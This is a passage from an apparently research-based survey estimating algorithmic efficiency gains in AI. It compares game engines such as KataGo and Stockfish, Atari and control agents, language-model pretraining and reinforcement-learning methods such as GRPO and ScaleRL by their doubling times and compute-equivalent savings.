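The number of tests is closer to the actual work on Stockfish, and a major contributor to the engine recommended it to Erdil and colleagues as a measure of effort. But it measures computer time better than thinking. A developer who tries twenty values of one setting can run more tests than one who develops a new way of evaluating positions. Prime Intellect's agents made 10,000 runs in two weeks for a 2% gain. If runs measured effort, those two weeks might count for more than much of the contest's earlier history, when people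 found far larger savings.

Progress can also increase the number of authors, because researchers tend to join a field when it seems to be advancing. Economists usually deal with this two-way causation by finding something that changes research effort and affects progress only through that effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find one.

More data doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Erdil and colleagues also studied the productivity of the whole US economy, using 67 years of data from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating β from λ. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

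### Comparing the two kinds of learning at equal effort

The fitted returns show no clear difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The central estimate is slightly higher for Atari than for vision, but the interval for vision lies entirely within the interval for Atari. The Atari figure also measures efficiency in frames, while the vision figure measures it in training compute.

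The number of vision authors doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for reinforcement learning. If research on reinforcement learning had grown as fast as research on vision, an r of 1.6 would give Atari a doubling time of about 8 months instead of 11, slightly shorter than vision's 9. The interval for r is so wide that the doubling time corrected for effort could be anywhere from under 4 months to 28 months.

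A better estimate would need yearly measurements of efficiency in both fields, in the same unit, and a count of the people and experiments devoted to improving it. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest because each record has a date and named contributors. But it omits failed attempts, and Atari has no equivalent contest.

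## Which gains are specific to games and which are general

Some gains in games come from ideas borrowed from other fields, and some from better ways to learn by trial and error. Others come from knowledge of a single game, as when a developer builds knowledge of Go into a Go program. A doubling time combines all these gains, but only some of them could make training more efficient on other tasks.

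### How to classify a gain

Three questions sort most cases:

- Does the method use the rules or structure of one game?
- Does it still help on a different task? Only the training method has to transfer. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi (Japanese chess) can't play Go well, although AlphaZero's method produces strong players of both.
- Does removing it cost about as much elsewhere? A method can help on every task and still matter far more in one game.

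The answers put most gains into one of four classes.

| Class | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task knowledge | Facts about one task | Marking the stones that a Go player can capture by a standard sequence of moves |
| Tuning to the benchmark | Settings or data that suit one test | Rainbow's new settings for very short Atari runs |
| General within reinforcement learning | An agent that acts and collects rewards, in any environment | Training repeatedly on stored experience |
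| General across machine learning | Only a neural network | Connections that let information skip a layer |

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

The Go program KataGo has the clearest breakdown of game-specific and general gains. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random moves and learns only by playing itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. KataGo passed ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about 1.4 processor-years compared with ELF's 74. Wu also roughly counted the operations in the self-play games, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, and again found a reduction of about 50-fold. Wu estimated ELF's count from the average length of its games, and both counts leave out the updates to the network.

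Wu then removed one technique at a time and retrained KataGo for about two days, long enough to reach roughly professional strength. The saving in the table is how many times longer training took to reach the same rating without that technique.

| Technique | What it does | Saving | Wu's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | Searches a quarter of moves deeply and the rest briefly, so that more games finish | 1.37× | General |
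| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then drops the bad ones from the training target | 1.25× | General |
| Global pooling | Gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× | General |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to guess the opponent's next move as well | 1.30× | General |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to guess who will hold each point, and by how much the winner will win | 1.65× | Go-specific |
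| Go features | Supplies facts such as which stones are close to capture, and shortens the end of the game | 1.55× | Go-specific |

The four general techniques multiply to 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to 2.6. Taking the Go-specific part out of the whole saving leaves

**50 / (1.65 × 1.55) ≈ 20**

This assumes that the factors multiply, so that each technique saves the same proportion with or without the others. It also assumes that factors from two-day runs hold for the 19-day run.

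The factor of 20 should not all be counted as general, because the six techniques together account for a factor of only 9.1 out of the total of 50. No experiment explains the remaining factor of 5.5. Wu attributes some of it to differences in infrastructure and implementation, and suspects that the short runs understate several techniques, because their value was still rising when the runs stopped. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it during training, and no experiment tested training without this. If the unexplained part divides between general and Go-specific gains in the same proportion as the measured part, the general saving is a factor of about 9.5.

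These differences would change any doubling time based on KataGo. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings. Excluding the Go-specific part leaves 4.3, which would make the doubling time about a third longer. Counting only the four general techniques that Wu measured leaves 1.8, which would make it three times as long as it is with all 5.6.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Only a game like Go has territory to predict, but Wu suggests more broadly that when an outcome is the sum of many parts, training a network to predict the parts shows it where it went wrong, which a win or loss alone doesn't. Global pooling, which gives the network a summary of the whole board, is clearly general because it resembles a method from image classification. But it may well save less in a game without tactics like Go's, in which a capture in one corner depends on threats in another.

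Other developers have reused parts of KataGo. The source code of miniosl, a shogi library, includes a network block from KataGo's documentation and a filter shaped to fit the columns of a shogi board. This is evidence that the design transfers, but it doesn't show how much compute the design saves in shogi.

### General and specific methods in chess

AlphaZero used less game-specific knowledge than KataGo. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on eight rotated and reflected copies of each position to exploit the symmetry of the Go board, and its developers tuned its search for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped both the copies and the tuning in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's inputs encode only the basic rules, and it used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of random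 exploration. It overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo, the leading shogi program, in less than two.

AlphaZero had less built-in knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero, so extra knowledge can't explain the eightfold reduction in compute between them. But AlphaGo Zero was never trained on chess, so nobody knows whether the same changes would have saved as much compute there. AlphaZero's network may also favour Go, because it detects the same local patterns all over the board and Go's rules are the same everywhere. Silver and colleagues consider chess and shogi a less natural fit because some of their rules depend on position. Chess pawns, for example, move only forward and may advance two squares only from their starting rank.

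For most of its history, Stockfish instead judged a position by adding up features that experts had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure, and used many chess-specific rules to decide which lines to search. Individual improvements can be tiny. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) lists a change that speeds up the calculation of which pieces are under threat. In 262,880 test games, the new version won only 632 more than it lost, a gain of less than 1 Elo.

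In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to judge positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine recalculates only part of the network after each move and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the method came from shogi and gained 93 Elo over the handcrafted evaluation in 60,000 fast games. At the exchange rates for 10-second games, that gain is equivalent to using about 1.6 times as much playing compute. It is only slightly more than the engine's average yearly gain from 2016 to 2021, which the Stockfish 14 announcement puts at about 80 Elo. That average includes the gain from NNUE.

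In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether, so the general method replaced the specific one. Later releases added chess-specific features to the network. Stockfish 18, two years later, gave it inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Version 19 also introduced quantisation-aware training, a general technique that prepares a network for low-precision arithmetic. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo, but the announcements don't show how much each change contributed.

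Better data helped as well. Stockfish 14 learned partly from billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, and for version 19 the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions. Stockfish therefore benefits from the compute that went into Leela, which measurements of playing compute don't include.

### What drives progress in Atari and simulated control

Most of the well-known improvements to Atari agents use no facts about any game. They deal with problems that any agent has when it learns from rewards:

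- **Replay.** The agent stores its past experience and trains on random samples from it, so each frame can serve many times. A refinement, prioritised replay, picks the steps that the agent predicted worst more often.
- **Double Q-learning.** An agent that estimates the value of every action and takes the highest estimate will tend to pick one that is too high. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes the remedy, which is to separate the choice of an action from the estimate of its value. In practice, one network makes the choice and another the estimate.
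- **Exploration noise.** Random disturbances inside the network make the agent try different actions. The network learns how large they should be.
- **World models.** The agent learns to predict what will happen next, so it can plan or practise without playing.
- **Auxiliary objectives.** The network also learns a second task, such as predicting its own later description of the scene, which gives it something to learn from when rewards are rare.

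*Rainbow* (2017) tested several such methods by removing them from the Rainbow agent one at a time. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning, which counts the rewards from several steps at once, mattered most. The full agent beat the versions without them in 53 of 57 games. Predicting a distribution of rewards was the next most important method, but it made no visible difference in the first 40 million frames. The same experiment might have shown no benefit from it on Atari 100k, which stops after 400,000 frames.

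Judging a method by its popularity can be misleading. Distributional methods drove much of the progress in 2017, but Dorner found that they played little part after mid-2018, as the leading agents switched to other approaches. Strong agents from 2024 and 2026 use them again.

Evidence from outside video games is mixed. In *Unraveling the Rainbow*, Corrêa, Jesus and colleagues (2025) applied Rainbow's components to scheduling jobs on factory machines. They cite an earlier study of their own that found no significant difference between Rainbow and plain DQN on one such problem, though it didn't test the components separately. In the 2025 study, several DQN-family agents matched or beat PPO, the usual choice for scheduling.

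A newer agent did transfer well, at least to other games. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six improvements to Rainbow and raised its interquartile mean on 60 Atari games from 1.9 to 7.4, with 200 million frames per game. With minor changes, such as a larger input image, the same agent finished difficult levels in three modern 3D games, while Rainbow stopped improving before it completed any of them. The most valuable of the six was a network design adapted from image recognition.

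### What reinforcement learning took from image recognition

Four kinds of improvement to image classifiers depend little on the data being images. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a similar range. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Sparsity leaves out many connections between units, which reduces the number of operations. Architecture search uses a program to try many designs and keep the best. The search procedure is general, but the winning design may be partly tuned to the benchmark used to select it.

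Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithmic progress on ImageNet mostly helped networks use compute more efficiently, and did much less to help them learn from fewer images. Researchers working on Atari and simulated control have often prioritized data instead, using more compute so that agents can learn from fewer frames.

Game-playing programs adopted residual connections early, and both AlphaGo Zero and KataGo use them. Agents that control simulated robots from images were much slower to adopt such methods. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *V-Simba* that these agents' networks still looked much like DQN's from a decade earlier, and that the standard agent, DrQ-v2, had a single normalisation layer and no residual connections. Their agent adds residual connections and more normalisation, along with a penalty on large weights and a distributional prediction of rewards. It matched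 or beat the best methods on 29 tasks. A million steps of training took 4.8 hours, compared with 5.4 for DrQ-v2, so the agent needed less experience without using more computing time.

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 agents, built from different combinations of techniques, on 14 control tasks. It also found that general methods for stabilising networks beat most of the methods designed for reinforcement learning. Normalisation even reduced the overestimation of rewards more than techniques invented for that purpose. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) then used strong regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its data too closely) to enlarge the critic, the network that predicts future rewards. The resulting agent led on 40 control tasks.

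Several smaller results fit this pattern:

- *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports that normalising one layer of DQN improved its Atari scores about as much as Rainbow's combination of methods did, without any retuning.
- In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a critic without normalisation failed almost completely at inserting a peg into a hole. Which of two kinds of normalisation it used made little difference.
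- *ANCRe* (2026) changes how residual connections link a network's layers and tests the same idea on language models and reinforcement learning. In the latter, a 16-layer network matched or beat one four times as deep.

Larger networks still cause more trouble in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls scaling them "far more delicate". A critic learns from targets that depend partly on its own predictions, and its data change as the agent improves. Sparsity seems to help here too. The paper cites work in which randomly removing connections before training made large agents easier to train. Sparsity benefits image classifiers differently, by reducing the number of operations they need.

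However, by the removal test, a general method can contribute a lot on one benchmark and little on another, even though it uses no knowledge of either. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that layer normalisation was essential for making a simulated dog trot and run, but performed very poorly on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, where a different kind of normalisation worked better.

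Part of the recent progress in control is therefore catching up. Layer normalisation dates from 2016, and residual connections are about as old. A field can improve quickly by importing methods that already work elsewhere, but it can import each method only once. A doubling time measured over such a period is a poor guide to how fast the field produces new ideas.

### Better models and better data in language

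The two largest known improvements in language modelling are both general. The Transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier words in a passage, and researchers have since used it for images and for game-playing agents. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text is more like a corrected setting, but it applies across language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to these two changes.

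In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides progress in language models into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, including the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and mixture-of-experts designs. Byrnes guesses that everything since the Transformer, apart from Chinchilla, adds up to about tenfold, or 30% a year.
- Methods that make it practical to process long texts, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.
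- Optimisations for particular hardware or a particular training setup. They have a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better training data.
- Changes that don't amount to efficiency, such as handling images or reasoning at length before answering.

Byrnes applies this to Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2. In one plausible split, data contributes the most, at eightfold, followed by cheaper hardware at sixfold, learning algorithms at fivefold and optimisations at 2.5-fold. These figures are guesses that multiply to exactly 600, so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

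*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the case for data more forcefully. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger training set aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also notes that developers spend heavily on data, putting the yearly revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each. Millidge argues from experience and offers no measurements, but proposes an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

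*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment. It pairs public model recipes with public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, trains the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scores them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Models alone improved 1.24-fold per year, a doubling time of about 39 months. Algorithmic progress measured without data therefore has a much longer doubling time than the usual 8 months.

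This result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and improvements that keep a very large training run stable don't show up in a small one. The experiment also left out synthetic data (text written by other models). But the choice of tests probably favours data. The Pile, which added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests contain little of that material.

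Some of the gain from new data looks like tuning to the benchmark. Removing that data would hurt performance less on a task that the data's creators didn't have in mind. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. Filtering out garbled pages, by contrast, ought to help on almost any task.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify as specific to games or general. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Stockfish similarly relies on compute that was used for Leela and isn't counted in Stockfish's own training.

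The table compares the main drivers in the two kinds of learning.

| Driver | Supervised learning and pretraining | Reinforcement learning in games and control |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Residual connections, normalisation, Transformer | The same methods, often years later |
| Sparsity | Cheaper image classifiers, mixture-of-experts models | Random pruning of large agents |
| Choice of data | Filtered and targeted text | Prioritised replay, KataGo's mix of deep and brief searches |
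| Extra prediction tasks | Predicting the reply in supervised Go programs | KataGo's extra targets, auxiliary objectives in control |
| Exploration | No counterpart, since the data already exist | Exploration noise |
| Correcting reward estimates | No counterpart, since the right answers are known | Double Q-learning |
| Examples written by experts | A large expense for language models | No counterpart in self-play |

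### When gains can't be separated

All of these breakdowns become inaccurate when one improvement changes the value of another. If two techniques do the same job, removing either one reduces performance only slightly because the other still does it, so multiplying the two small losses understates their combined effect. Multiplying counts the gain twice when two techniques work only as a pair, because removing either one loses the whole gain.

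Reinforcement learning has many such cases. Clark and colleagues dropped double Q-learning, which corrects overestimated values, because their agent's newer update rule does not take the maximum that causes the overestimation. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a related correction often made agents worse once their networks had good regularisation. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports poor results from normalising the layers that also produce exploration noise, probably because the normalisation and the noise interfere with each other. A technique that was valuable in 2016 can therefore be useless or harmful in a later agent.

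Gains are also harder to attribute when an agent combines several changes. Kim and colleagues complain that several well-known agents, including BBF and EfficientZero, introduced better network designs together with complex new algorithms, which hid how much the designs contributed. Clark and colleagues' tests on five Atari games show that this contribution can be large. Their full agent scored 7.7, and Rainbow with the new network but none of their other changes scored 6.3.

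The language-model experiment contains a less obvious example. Its write-up describes the gains from data and models as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. If the compute savings were independent, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, data's share depends on which gain is counted first. Counting data first gives it 12-fold and leaves 1.25-fold for models, while counting models first gives them 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for data.

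Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to deal with this problem in vision, averaging each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added. For the language experiment, the same method would attribute a factor of about 7 to data and about 2.1 to models. These factors multiply to the right total, but neither is the saving a developer would get from making only one of the changes.

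KataGo's Go-specific factor of 2.6 has the same weakness, because Wu never removed both Go-specific techniques at once. If each technique partly makes up for the absence of the other, training without both might take four times as much compute, which would reduce the 50-fold total gain to a general gain of 12.5-fold. If one technique helps only in combination with the other, training without both might take as little as 1.65 times as much compute, leaving a general gain of about 30-fold. One more training run without either technique would narrow this range considerably.

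## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

Games and image recognition differ in many ways, so a gap between their rates of progress may not be due to the difference between reinforcement and supervised learning. Language models avoid much of this problem because developers now train the same network with both methods, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning.

### Learning from checkable answers

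The reinforcement stage uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a piece of code that has to pass tests. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
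3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, carries out the third step with

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute used on that problem.

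DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, discards problems on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, and samples new ones until the batch is full. Both methods limit how much a single update can change the probability of each token, but DAPO sets a looser limit on increases than on decreases, which helps keep the model's attempts varied.

### Two kinds of training on one model

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of training in FLOP on the same models and the same test. They pretrained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO.

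For a model of a given size, the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. With a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on maths problems.

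This makes it harder to measure progress in reinforcement learning separately. Better pretraining data may improve the results of reinforcement learning even when the algorithm is unchanged. A fair comparison of two reinforcement learning methods therefore has to start both from the same pretrained model.

The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. It barely raised the share that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts, and using the compute for more pretraining often raised that share more.

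In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning usually raised first-attempt accuracy but reduced the number of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. The same training run can therefore look like a large efficiency gain on one measure and a loss on another. In one of the exceptions, training a model on maths raised its first-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

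### Changes that raise the ceiling and changes that add speed

The largest public study of reinforcement-learning methods for language models is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. One run alone took 100,000 hours. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve,

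**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

where R is the share of held-out problems that the model answers correctly after compute C, and R₀ is its value at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding a short initial stretch, and it closely predicted the rest. The curve put the ceiling at 0.645. A power law, the usual form for pretraining loss, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same data, although the model was levelling off near 0.65.

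Some changes in method raised the ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because small numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them had been distorting the updates. Replacing DAPO's update formula with either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO, also raised the ceiling considerably.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model raised its ceiling further.

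| Version of ScaleRL | Hours to reach half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

The versions with longer answers and larger batches took more than four times as long to reach half their total gain, so they would have ranked below the standard recipe in a short test. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, but that comparison excludes pretraining compute.

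Other changes mainly affected speed. They included how the program averages over attempts, how it rescales rewards, and whether it penalises long answers. The largest gain came from letting some processors generate new attempts continuously while others updated the network. Part of this gain came from less idle processor time, so it would not show up in a FLOP count.

The distinction between ceiling and speed isn't clear-cut, though. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and undid one change at a time, most versions ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling, about as close as repeated runs of one recipe are to each other. Even restoring DAPO's formula or lower precision barely changed the ceiling, although both had mattered a great deal in the original recipe. As with the components of Atari agents, the value of a change depends on what else is in the system.

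Different ceilings also cause trouble for the compute-equivalent gain. Solving the curve for compute gives

**C = C_mid × ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)**

The precision experiment gave ceilings of 0.52 for the older method and 0.61 for the newer one. If both methods start at 0.30 with the same C_mid and a B of 2, the newer method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at a target of 0.45, 2.3 at 0.50 and 9.5 at 0.519. The older method never reaches 0.53, so the saving there is infinite. Such a pair could therefore give almost any doubling time, depending on the target.

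This gives some support to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which lists reinforcement learning among the changes that aren't really efficiency gains. However, at performance levels the older method can reach, the saving is well defined and measurable.

The ceiling can also be hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two training runs. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and coding flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. An estimate of the ceiling from a short run may therefore be very unreliable.

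### Savings from newer methods

Several papers compare how much compute different methods need. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces DPPO, which drops some of the material that GRPO or DAPO would train on. *sGPO* (2026) describes a method that first profiles the training problems by running the model on them, and then needs much less training. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own attempts.

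| Method | Baseline | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO with DPPO, moderate pruning | DAPO | Qwen3-8B, school maths | 1.38 times faster, accuracy up 0.24% |
| DAPO with DPPO, heavy pruning | DAPO | Qwen3-8B, school maths | 1.92 times faster, accuracy down 0.29% |
| sGPO | DAPO | 7-billion-parameter model, competition maths | 2.5 times fewer FLOP, with the highest average accuracy of the methods tested |
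| GRPO | Distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher | Smaller student model, maths | Distillation used 1.7 times as much compute and still scored 0.3 points lower |

The sGPO figure is the easiest to compare with the records for supervised learning because it counts operations and includes the profiling, which took almost a fifth of the total. DAPO appeared in March 2025 and sGPO in June 2026, so the 2.5-fold saving took 15 months. That is a doubling time of about 11 months, slightly longer than the 8.4 months for pretraining.

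That estimate is as fragile as the one for Go, since it also rests on two systems. The baseline was more than a year old, and sGPO's developers chose it. Knapsack RL, a rival method in the same test, used only about 10% less compute than DAPO, so an estimate based on it would have implied very slow progress. But developers can combine some of these methods, so the best recipe of 2026 may save more compute than any single method.

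Which method is more efficient depends on the setting. GRPO was more efficient than distillation in all three software systems the researchers used in their tests, but distillation has produced very large savings elsewhere, as with DistilBERT.

### Estimates for post-training as a whole

Anson Ho and Arden Berg took a different approach in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), asking how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect as reinforcement learning. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first, and it was probably built on GPT-4o.

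Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the gain was about 9 times. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates were mostly around 10 times but varied widely, ranging from 1 to 100 times for Anthropic's models.

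Only part of this gain comes from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about 3 in a tenfold gain. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training also depends on using more compute per answer.

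The method has other weaknesses. Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model started from. Their curve also attributes improvements from better pretraining algorithms to compute, which overstates the value of extra compute and could understate the gain from reasoning. The gain was widespread, but about 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

This tenfold gain was a single step, so it does not establish a yearly rate. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and a preview of o1 followed in September. Spreading the gain over those four months would give a doubling time of five weeks, but nobody has shown that developers could repeat it that often.

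Ho's 2026 compilation for Epoch AI lists two other figures for post-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual techniques usually improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. That range isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since the techniques include ways of using a finished model, such as giving it tools. It also doesn't show how often new gains arrive. The second figure, a threefold improvement a year, or a doubling time of 7.6 months, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

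Ho concluded that public data on post-training compute was too sparse to estimate a reliable trend, and that still seems true. None of the four estimates that Tadepalli pooled in October 2026 covers reinforcement learning separately, and developers have released only scattered figures. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

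Faster progress in capabilities is hard to interpret without compute figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Better algorithms could explain it, but so could more compute. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warns that such growth can't continue for long. Once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year.

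Khatri and colleagues also made the comparison closest to a proper record of progress. They trained one model on the same maths problems with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, DAPO and two other developers. ScaleRL reached the highest ceiling. But most of the recipes date from 2025, and the DeepSeek version became unstable after about 6,000 hours. To estimate a doubling time, researchers would need methods from several years and a target that every method can reach.

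### How much a model can learn from a reward

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train language models. He compares how much information reinforcement learning and supervised learning give the model for each token it processes.

In pretraining, the model learns the correct answer for every token it predicts. A model such as GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits of information. Most tokens are fairly predictable once the model knows some language, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training.

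In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. Ord gives the overall range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less.

An attempt gives at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, each attempt gives only about 0.01 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. The essay *Bits per sample* adds this point to Ord's and argues that an attempt gives far less than one bit for most of training.

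Ord acknowledges several limits to the argument. The figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn. Partial credit could supply more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a solution worked nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does. Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of models' improvement more than their performance on the tasks they are trained on.

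The evidence is mixed on how broadly reinforcement learning improves language models. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems and found that, on many other kinds of task, one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did better on most benchmarks, although developers may have trained them for some of those tasks.

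Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, examines measured performance rather than information. In the charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, the model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

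A web version, *How well does RL scale?*, goes further and estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for this ratio, but Jones's result for Hex, in which 10 times more training replaced 15 times more search, gives 225 instead of 1,000. That would reduce the millionfold estimate to a factor of about 50,000. Estimates built this way can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

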